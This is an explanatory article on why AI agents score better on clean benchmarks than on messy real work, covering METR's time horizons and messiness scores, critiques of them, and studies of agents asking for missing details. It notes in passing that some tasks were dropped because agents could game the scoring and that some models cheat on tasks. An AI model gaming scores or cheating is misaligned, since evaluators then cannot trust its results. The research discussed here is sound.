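# Clean benchmarks and demonstrations versus messy real-world tasks for AI agents

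## What makes a task clean or messy?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's own software. It takes an action, reads the result and takes another, until it stops and returns its work. Researchers compare agents mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Agents often do well on benchmarks and in companies' staged product demonstrations, then do worse on work that looks much the same, partly because of differences in the tasks themselves. A clean task has a stated goal, materials already gathered, a stable environment and an easy way to check success, while a messy task lacks several of these.

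### The parts of a test

To turn a model into an agent, developers put it inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its steps in a loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small practice set before measuring the model's performance, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. The agent works in an environment, which includes everything the agent can read or change during the task and everything that can affect the agent, such as files, databases, web pages, other programs and people who answer messages.

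Benchmark tasks have a standard form. Most of the longer tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) come from HCAST, a METR collection. Each HCAST task consists of instructions (a sentence to a few paragraphs), starter resources such as code, data and documentation, and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. The scoring function is an automated grader, a program that scores a submission without human judgement. Automated graders are one kind of verifier, a term that covers anything that can establish whether a result is right, including an accountant who checks the totals.

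The same paper introduced the time horizon, now the best-known measure of what agents can do. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is one half. METR had professionals do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

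probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds, and the longest took many hours. METR measured GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and o3 (2025) at about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

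An agent's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish much sooner than people do. An agent's odds of success can also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Since those tasks were similar in length, something else separated the consistent successes from the consistent failures.

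### One job, described twice

Suppose, as an invented case, that a company produces its monthly sales report with a short program, and the program needs fixing.

In the clean version, the agent's instructions name the file and quote the error message. The same folder contains the month's data, a spreadsheet that shows exactly what the report should look like, and a test that compares the agent's report with that spreadsheet. The job is finished when the test passes. Nobody else changes anything in the folder, and if the agent ruins the file, it can restore the original and start again.

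In the messy version, a sales manager writes, "Can you fix the monthly report? The numbers look off." The shared drive holds three copies of the program that generates it, and the one called USE_THIS is the oldest. Refunds and corrections are added to the report's database every night, so a total that was right on Monday is wrong by Tuesday. The woman who wrote the program left in the spring, and there is no test for it. At six o'clock on the first of the month, the system emails whatever the program produces to every regional office.

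Both versions may need the same one-line code repair, but everything around it differs, and each difference has a name.

The manager's message makes the task underspecified because it leaves open something she will use to judge the result. The numbers may look off because they are wrong, or because the finance department changed how it counts refunds, and the fix for one case would be wrong in the other. *AM-Bench* (2026) isolates the effect of missing information by keeping the underlying job constant. It turns each of 48 fully specified tasks into six underspecified variants, 288 in all, by editing elements such as the request, the information about tools and the workspace.

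The three copies of the program are an example of scattered and conflicting information. *DuMateBench* (2026) recreates this problem with outdated material, duplicate records and similarly named files whose contents differ, and the agent must work out which to trust before it acts. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) kept file and function names out of all 33 of its task descriptions, because an agent that receives them skips the exploration phase. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "openness" for how much an agent must find out before and while it acts. Openness affects scores, as in *WorkWorlds* (2026), where agents did better when the environment had been prepared for the task in advance.

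The nightly corrections make the environment dynamic. An agent can do every step correctly and still submit an outdated answer because it did not check again for changes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on desktop computers, reproduces this with services that change the facts of a task while the agent works on it.

When the programmer left, the sales office lost her tacit knowledge, the things that experienced workers know and use but have not written down. Kwa and colleagues use the broader term "context" for information that experienced employees bring to a task but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. A software maintainer, for example, remembers past bugs, knows where things are in the code, and knows whether the organisation would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. For tasks that an agent cannot complete from the files alone,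 *OSWorld 2.0* provides a simulated user who has some of the missing facts, but the sales office no longer has anyone who can supply them.

Without the test, the agent also has no verifier to consult while it works. Its mistakes last, too, because nobody can recall a wrong figure from every regional office once the six o'clock email has gone out.

### METR's own account of its tasks

Several of these properties are scarce in the tasks behind the time horizon, and METR has been open about it. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

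- Scoring is automatic. Code running in the environment determines the final score, which restricts the form a solution can take and tends to leave less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements.
- No task involves other autonomous agents. Having to coordinate or compete with them would probably make tasks harder, because the agent would have to predict what they will do.
- Resource limits are lax. Few tasks turn on the careful use of something that can run out.
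- Very few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because punishing tasks would have made the human timings more expensive to collect. The paper's contrast is chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning.
- Environments are static. They mostly stay as they are unless the agent acts on them.

The list covers the sales report's missing test, nightly corrections and irrevocable email, but not its vague request or departed programmer. The paper deals with those two elsewhere. It counts poor specification among the messy details that benchmarks usually omit, and it says that its tasks need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. It also scores its tasks on 16 "messiness factors", a longer list that includes the five.

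The meaning of "messy" is not quite settled, even inside METR. Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors wrote a note for METR that listed low versus high context, well-defined versus poorly defined, and messy versus non-messy as three separate contrasts. In the wider sense of the word, a messy task can be high-context, poorly defined, or messy in the narrower sense.

METR writes on its time-horizons page that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". It adds that most jobs tend to require dealing with other people and to involve measures of success that no algorithm can score. Routine maintenance makes a benchmark cleaner still. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and it changed or removed others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors,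 or an agent could easily game the score. These repairs are sensible, but they would also have changed or removed the sales manager's message.

### Length and difficulty are separate matters

A long task can be clean. One of the eight-hour tasks in Kwa and colleagues is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The target is a thirtyfold improvement, achieved by writing custom code for graphics processors, with all functions preserved. The task requires scarce technical skill, but it is clean because the goal is a specific number, the materials are provided, and nothing changes during the work. A messy task can also be short, as with the sales report, which might have taken the woman who wrote the program five minutes.

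In METR's sense, a task is long when each step depends on what the worker learned from earlier steps. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

A task's length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from one of METR's code repositories. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and METR could use both solutions without changes. Across the set, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Much of a task's length can be the time a newcomer spends learning the context, so METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

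Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

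These properties tend to occur together. Kwa and colleagues found that their messier tasks tended to be longer, and they had very few short tasks with a high messiness score, so measuring the effect of messiness requires controlling for length. The effect is also hard to guess, because what is messy for a person is evidently not always messy for an agent. In a small experiment, the researchers took a task that asked for a fact from a folder of research papers, "according to the AR report". They gave the folders random numbers for names, gave the files meaningless names, and dropped the report's name from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of the model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading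 clue, it searched more broadly. This was one task and about a hundred runs, so chance may account for some of the gain.

### How far a clean result carries over

Clean tests still measure skills that messy work requires. In both versions of the sales-report task, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, find a fault and repair it. Clean conditions also make comparison fair, since every agent gets the same materials and the same grader. It remains unclear how much of an agent's performance on clean tasks carries over to messy ones, and the form of the decline matters a good deal.

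Messiness might shorten every agent's time horizon by roughly the same proportion. Clean benchmarks would then overstate what agents can do today but give roughly the right rate of progress. Or newer models might be improving mainly on clean tasks, in which case the rate would be wrong too. An error in the rate changes forecasts much more, as a calculation in Kwa and colleagues shows. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling every 218 days, they reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

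METR's defenders and critics disagree on this point. The later METR note places little weight on any single model's time horizon (the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20) but stands by the long-run trend. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, in part because the tasks are so unrealistic. Unrealistic tasks alone don't support that conclusion, because the trend would still hold if messiness shortened horizons by a constant factor. Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more serious if it holds up. He reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that horizons are far shorter on real work and that the gap is widening.

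METR has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

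## How has messiness been scored, and how far does success fall with it?

METR's time-horizon paper includes the best-known attempt to score messiness. While reading records of agents' runs, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents did worse when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for information. In one task, the agent's files included a document explaining an unfamiliar programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the document only after an error.

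Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks. Success rates on individual tasks had an average correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of models, and a correlation of 0.38 remained after the researchers controlled for task length and model ability. Something besides length made certain tasks hard for all the models, and messiness was an obvious candidate.

### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

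The researchers listed 16 properties that they expected to make real tasks harder than METR's and to affect how well agents perform. Two contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. Each property that a task had added one point, so a messiness score can run from 0 to 16. METR lists the properties without grouping them, but they fall into five rough families:

| Family | Property | What earns the point |
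|---|---|---|
| How the work is judged | Scoring not fully automatic | A person has to score some of the work, or the instructions contain a rule that the scoring program does not check |
| | Unstated scoring criteria | The instructions leave out part of what the score depends on, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
| | Unstated purpose | Work could meet the letter of the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
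| | No ready-made check | The task offers no way to test an answer midway, so checking takes real work |
| Limits and mistakes | Scarce resource | Success turns on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| | Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state, even if it has done nothing obviously foolish |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner would have more than a one-in-five chance of permanently lowering the score during the first half of the work |
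| Surroundings | Changing environment | Things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing |
| | Unclear causes | The agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions produced an effect |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must keep pace with other agents or services, or run several live processes at once |
| | Opponents | Another agent or program exploits the agent's weaknesses |
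| Unfamiliar ground | Information seeking | The agent must gather facts that it would not already know |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or feature is a major source of the difficulty |
| | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
| Changes to the agent | Self-modification | The agent must alter part of itself or build itself a new tool |
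| | Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Some definitions are stricter than their names suggest. A task with no scoring rules earns no point for lacking them if it is clear what a good answer looks like, as with a question about how many days March 2022 had. The "unstated purpose" point goes to tasks such as training a small language model to a required accuracy, where an agent could hit the target with a model too slow for anyone to use, such as one that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word.

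These definitions give the messy version of the invented sales report about eight points. The task comes from real work, and the agent has to find out how the office counts refunds. The database changes overnight, so the agent may not know whether a total moved because of its repair or because of a correction. There is no test for the result. A manager judges it, she has not said what criteria she will use, and a program that only printed plausible numbers would be no use to her. A strict rater might add a ninth point for the six o'clock email. The programmer's departure adds no points, because no property on the list covers missing tacit knowledge. The list also has no property for conflicting copies of a file, which count only as one more thing the agent has to find out.

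Tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, the two collections that contain METR's longer tasks, had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. The sales report might have taken its original programmer five minutes, but it would score as high as the messiest task in either collection.

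These scores are fairly crude because they weight every property equally, although needing to retrain oneself is a very different problem from having no test to run. Several properties also require judgement, and the paper doesn't report how often the three raters agreed. Raters can differ a lot. In another experiment in the paper, contractors' scores for METR's internal pull requests had correlations of only 50 to 60%, compared with about 90% for the code's maintainers.

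### How far success falls

Messier tasks tend to take longer, and agents do worse on longer tasks anyway. Kwa and colleagues therefore take the success rate that length alone would predict, from the time-horizon curve σ((log h − log t) × β), and compare it with what happened:

excess success = observed success − predicted success

The model o1, for example, had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time on a 39-minute task. If it succeeded in only 30% of its runs, its excess success on that task would be −20 percentage points, and the shortfall would be due to chance or to some factor other than length.

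The researchers plotted excess success against messiness for the HCAST tasks and fitted a straight line. The slope was b = −0.081, so each extra point of messiness went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to what task length would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251, a correlation of −0.5), which is substantial for such a blunt score. Other sources of variation could include properties missing from the list, errors in the human timings, and luck.

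The paper defines excess success in two ways, and the slope means something different under each. The caption of the messiness plot uses the plain difference given above, so one extra messiness point lowers a predicted 50% success rate to about 42%. A later appendix, on how models' results correlate, divides that difference by the predicted success rate. Under that definition, the same point would lower the rate only to about 46%. Percentage points are the more natural reading, since the caption belongs to the plot that shows the relationship.

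### What a point of messiness costs

Two calculations give a sense of scale. Both are simple arithmetic on the paper's figures, and neither is a result that METR published.

The first extends the straight line beyond METR's tasks. Moving from the average score of 3.2 to a score of 12, near the middle of the range for a research paper, adds 8.8 points. At 8.1 percentage points each, that would lower the success rate by about 71 percentage points. But o3, the strongest model in the paper, averaged only 65% on HCAST tasks, so the line would put its success rate below zero. The line must therefore bend somewhere, but no task scored above 8, so the data can't show where. Kwa and colleagues call it a linear approximation, meant to give an intuitive sense of the effect's size. We can't use its slope to determine whether the agents of the time would have written a good research paper one time in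 five or never.

The second calculation turns lost success into lost time horizon, and needs a value for β, the steepness of the curve. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds four times out of five, and it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Taking five as a middle value:

- For σ to give 80%, the quantity inside it must equal ln 4, or about 1.39.
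- A fivefold difference in task length is ln 5, or about 1.61, on the logarithmic scale.
- β is therefore 1.39 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.86 per natural-log unit.

Near 50% success, a small change in the input to σ changes its output by a quarter as much. For success to fall by 0.081, the input must therefore fall by 0.081 × 4, or 0.324. Dividing by β gives 0.376 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 1.46 in task length. One extra point of messiness lowers an agent's chance of success about as much as making the task one and a half times as long, and it shortens the agent's horizon by the same factor.

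The messiest tasks in the collections score 4.8 points above the average for messiness. If each point shortens the horizon by the same factor, 4.8 points shorten it by a factor of about six, so an agent with a two-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would have one of about 20 minutes on the messiest. If success instead falls in a straight line, it drops from 50% to about 11% over those 4.8 points, which the same curve converts to a horizon shorter by a factor of about 11. Both versions fit a drop of 8 percentage points in success per messiness point near the middle, but their estimates differ by nearly a factor of two within the range of METR's own data.

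The value of β is also less certain than it looks. METR cautions that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% ones, because both come from a single curve with two parameters. Comparing them recovers the steepness that METR fitted, but does not test whether the curve has the right shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 re-analysis, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that is right, the 80% horizon is about 50 times shorter than the 50% one, β falls to about 0.35, and a point of messiness shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 1.5. However, the re-analysis did not have the raw human timings and had to treat the timings as exact. The dispute matters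 less for forecasts, because the re-analysis finds that the correction moves dates by no more than about a year.

### Whether messiness is the cause

Kwa and colleagues chose the 16 properties partly because they seemed to hurt the models of the time, and expected every one of them to make tasks harder. They say this makes the list "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". The measured link between messiness and failure is therefore probably stronger than it would be with a neutrally chosen list. They also expect adjustments based on the messiness score to work less well for models released long before or long after the analysis, which covered models up to the spring of 2025.

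Subtracting predicted success does not fully separate the effect of length from that of messiness, and the error can go either way. If long tasks often fail because they are messy, the curve will already include some of those failures as an effect of length, and the slope will understate the effect of messiness. But the curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and Fithian found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Wherever the curve predicts too much success on longer tasks, the shortfall will look like an effect of messiness, because longer tasks are also messier.

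The messiness results depend on accurate human timings. If METR recorded a task at 39 minutes but it takes people 78, then with β at 0.86 the curve should predict about 36% success for o1 instead of 50%. That 14-point difference is equivalent to nearly two points of messiness, so one bad timing can create or hide an effect as large as the one METR was looking for. Such errors are quite possible because HCAST tasks had only about three successful human attempts each on average, and 21 of the 97 had none that METR could use, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

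A more direct way to establish a cause is to keep the job the same and change how messy it is. METR did this once, with the scrambled folder of research papers. Scrambling the folder increased the time people took from 24 to 53 minutes, but raised o1's success from 34% to 50%. The result is even more surprising in terms of excess success. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts about 60% success on the original version and 43% on the scrambled one, so o1 went from 26 points below its prediction to 7 points above it.

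One task cannot overturn a pattern across 97, but this one shows a weakness in the score. None of the 16 properties concerns file names or misleading clues, and the agent has to search for information in both versions, so both might well have received the same score. The misleading report name decided the outcome, and a rater working through the list would probably have missed it.

Human time is an even weaker guide for work done on a screen. *OSWorld 2.0* compared how hard its desktop tasks were for people, judged by completion time, with how hard they were for agents. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, so human time was a better predictor of how much work an agent would do than of whether it would succeed. The paper attributes the difference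 partly to the demands of seeing and operating a screen. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. Messiness scores don't count features such as an awkward menu, which could affect an agent's success more than several of the properties that are counted.

### A second attempt, with newer models

In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried a similar method on newer models, to find out why agents are so much stronger on some tasks than on others. This time an AI model, GPT-5.4, rated the tasks. It explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the tools an agent would have, then graded about 25 properties, most of them yes or no.

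Several of the properties were METR's in reverse, such as whether the agent can easily check its work or recover from a mistake. Others were new. GPT-5.4 judged whether a task resembled the work that models probably train on, whether known approaches were enough to solve it, and whether an agent could improve its score in small steps. The measure of difficulty was again the gap between observed and predicted success, averaged over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

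The researcher found almost no evidence that these properties predicted agents' success beyond what task length already predicted. The three properties the researcher had named as most promising before the full analysis had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect ran opposite to the expected direction. Among the wider set, only one property had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Tasks that agents could solve by combining known approaches were somewhat easier than their length would predict, but this result only just reached significance, and on only one of three statistical measures.

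The researcher did not conclude that the properties of a task are unimportant, and gave several reasons for caution:

- All the tasks are automatically gradable, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The differences may be much larger outside that range.
- GPT-5.4 may have rated some tasks badly. The researcher spot-checked only a limited number of its ratings, and some of the definitions were vague.
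- A yes-or-no answer throws away information about how strongly a task has a property.
- The success rates are noisy too. A model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and some tasks rely on websites that have changed since people were timed on them.
- Several properties may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

The overlap matters most for the comparison with METR's result. Kwa and colleagues added up 16 properties and found that the total predicted failure. The later analysis tested properties one at a time or in a few set combinations, without totaling them. Several weak effects can add up to a visible one, so both results could be correct. The two lists also differ, and the second omits changing environments, live coordination and opponents. A weaker result in later models is also unsurprising, because Kwa and colleagues warned that their list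 might not age well.

The null result counts against simple explanations. For example, if agents failed on METR's longer tasks mainly because they lacked an easy way to check their work, the data should have shown some sign of it. The researcher's best guess is that agents do well on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step. The data did not clearly support either idea.

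### Witkin's case against the graph

METR divided its tasks into a messier and a less messy half, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR treats messiness as a check on its main result, but Witkin argues that there is a strong case for making this the main result, because METR accepts that the messier tasks are closer to real software work. He adds that it would never have had the same impact.

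He is right that the chart deserved more attention, but 30% is not a good estimate of success on real work. The messier half contains more of the long tasks, so some of the failures are due to length. With an average messiness score of 3.2 and a maximum of 8, plenty of tasks in that half are still fairly clean, which suggests that success on very messy work would have been lower. The figure is also old. METR estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which had found similar improvement over time on messier and cleaner tasks.

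Witkin directs most of his criticism at the human timings, which also underlie the messiness result. METR recruited the people it timed largely through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin calls the worst possible arrangement for measuring how long something takes, because slow workers earn more. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. METR's review of recordings found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the timings are too long, possibly by a lot, and that this makes the time horizons too long as well.

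The direction of the error is less certain than he suggests. Kwa and colleagues say that their pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The researchers also counted only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if slower workers tend to fail. They expect this bias to be greatest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Those tasks also tend to be the messiest, so if METR recorded them as too short, the curve predicted too much success on them, and some of the apparent effect of messiness comes from the timing error.

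Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, but METR used only some of the tasks for its time horizons. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. He is concerned that memorised answers raise scores unevenly, which would make it hard to tell whether success reflects ability. If the public tasks are also the cleaner ones, memorised answers would raise success on clean tasks and make messiness appear to reduce success more than it does.

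METR usually argues that such errors change the level of the time horizon but not its growth rate. In a January 2026 note, it says that adding random error to the human timings made little difference to the results, and that even errors related to task length would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks far faster than METR's recruits did while saving little time on the short ones, which would compress the range of task lengths and flatten the trend. METR partly concedes this in the same note, saying that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

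The defence works much better for the trend than for messiness. The trend spans six years and a several-thousandfold rise in horizons, so it can hold despite considerable error in individual tasks. The messiness slope comes from comparing fewer than a hundred tasks with one another, so errors in individual timings matter far more. METR's note says that the researchers did the minimum work needed to make the main result sufficiently robust, and that the data are insufficient for some secondary analyses. It does not specify which analyses, but the messiness regression is probably one of them.

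## What do agents do when the goal is not fully stated?

METR's messiness score adds up 16 properties, so it can't show how much any one of them hurts agents' performance. Unstated goals are among the easiest to study separately, because researchers can delete part of a complete task's instructions and run the same agent on both versions. Several groups have done this since 2025, and most also let agents ask for the missing part.

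### Three kinds of gap

Common sense is enough to interpret some ambiguous requests. One METR task asked about "the tallest building in the world in 1972". Kwa and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-4o once took this to mean the tallest building completed that year, while o1-preview, released a few months later, included buildings that were already standing. GPT-4o's mistake belongs to an earlier generation of models. Common sense is less help with a request to filter a database for "countries in the Middle East", because people define the region differently.

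Other requests have one meaning but leave out a fact that somebody could supply. A database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how many seconds count as quick. This example and the Middle East one come from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI.

The instructions can also leave out a standard that someone will use to judge the result, such as how long a report should be or which of a project's unwritten conventions code reviewers expect. Asking about it may not help, because people often can't describe such a standard until they see work that breaks it.

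The sales manager's message about the monthly report had all three gaps. "The numbers look off" was ambiguous, the message left out how finance counts refunds, and nobody had said what a good report looks like.

### Ask, assume or explore

When a goal leaves something out, an agent can look for the answer itself, guess, or ask. Exploring requires little from the user, but it can't uncover what someone knows and hasn't written down. Agents also don't always explore well. In one METR security exercise, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's encoding.

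Asking has costs too. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, another Scale AI study, list the interruption itself, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the trust a user loses in an agent that asks too much. They say an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds those costs. In its simplest form, the rule is:

ask if p × C > I

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C is the loss from redoing the work, and I is the loss from the interruption.

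Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it has misread the manager's message, and that a wrong repair would waste three hours. Guessing would waste an average of 0.4 × 180 = 72 minutes. If answering a question would take the manager ten minutes, the agent should ask. If it is equally unsure about a column heading that takes two minutes to change, guessing wastes less than a minute on average, so it should pick one.

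The break-even point is p = I ÷ C. For the three-hour repair, this is 10 ÷ 180, or about 6%, so the agent should ask even when it is 90% sure. If the wrong figures might go out in the six o'clock email, C is much larger and the threshold is even lower.

An agent can lower its chance of guessing wrong by exploring first. Suppose a wrong guess wastes three hours and asking the manager takes ten minutes. If looking through the refund records cuts the chance of a wrong guess from 40% to 5%, guessing wastes nine minutes on average, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Asking is also not worthwhile if the manager is unlikely to give a useful reply. With a 40% chance of a wrong guess and a one-in-ten chance of a useful reply, asking saves about seven minutes on average, less than the ten minutes it takes.

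The later an agent asks for clarification, the more work it may have to redo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods for deciding when to ask treat information as equally useful at every stage. Many of them use a fixed threshold. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask if the rating reaches the threshold. A single threshold can't suit both the column heading and the email, because the right one depends on how serious a mistake would be.

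### Cutting bug reports down to a summary

An early experiment on coding agents came from Carnegie Mellon University. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had already screened the issues for clarity. GPT-4o cut each one to a summary, with instructions to leave out the details that a coding agent would need. The researchers then compared three settings:

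- The agent had the complete issue.
- The agent had only the summary, and nobody to ask.
- The agent had the summary and had to question a simulated user. This was GPT-4o again, holding the full issue and the names of the files to change. If it lacked an answer, it told the agent so.

Every model did better when it asked questions than when it didn't, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but still worse than when it had the complete issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These percentages reflect total success, not just the improvement from asking questions, so they favor agents that could already solve many issues from the summary alone.

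The paper is inconsistent about Sonnet 4's absolute success rate with questions. The text puts it below 50%, while one table implies more than 60%. The summaries also left out more than most real vague reports, which tend to keep some error messages and code. Some models may also have already known the answers. Given a vague summary about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly guessed which cutoff was at fault. The experiment can't distinguish whether this came from expertise or memory of the benchmark.

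### Whether agents notice

The agents in the comparison above had to ask questions. In a separate test, each agent received either the complete issue or the summary and decided for itself whether to ask. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear, while the strongest prompt said that the agent's success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Did not ask when details were missing (neutral → strong prompt) | Asked when nothing was missing (neutral → strong prompt) |
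|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Llama asked more questions about everything when encouraged to ask, while DeepSeek asked less when the prompt pressed it to ask more. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, though it performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. The test covered only an agent's first three turns, so it would not have counted later questions.

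The questions varied in usefulness too. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen, when forced to ask, about six, but they got nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for information they couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. Qwen sometimes searched for a file after the user had already given its location.

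*ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sort order. CodeLlama-70B asked no questions and sorted by ID, which was wrong.

### Shorter briefs for office work

OpenAI tried something similar outside programming with GDPval, its benchmark of professional work products such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. The best model in the original paper matched or beat human experts on just under half the tasks. Those results came from standard prompts, which give the full context. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) also tested shorter prompts, cut to 42% of their original length on average by removing directions for finding data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the job, and detailed expectations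 about formatting.

Expert human graders rated GPT-5's work lower when it had the shorter prompts, and it struggled in particular to work out the context. It had nobody to ask, so it could only explore or make assumptions. The experiment used one model and an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with GDPval's main results. The shorter prompts also left out several kinds of information at once, so a lower grade could reflect problems that need different fixes, such as using the wrong data or choosing a layout the grader disliked.

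### Later models, with and without questions

Pu and colleagues built 285 incomplete variants of tasks from three agent benchmarks by deleting one or two pieces of information from each. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew what was missing. The results are clearest for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external software tools, because each of its variants came from a different original task. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

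| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 55% |
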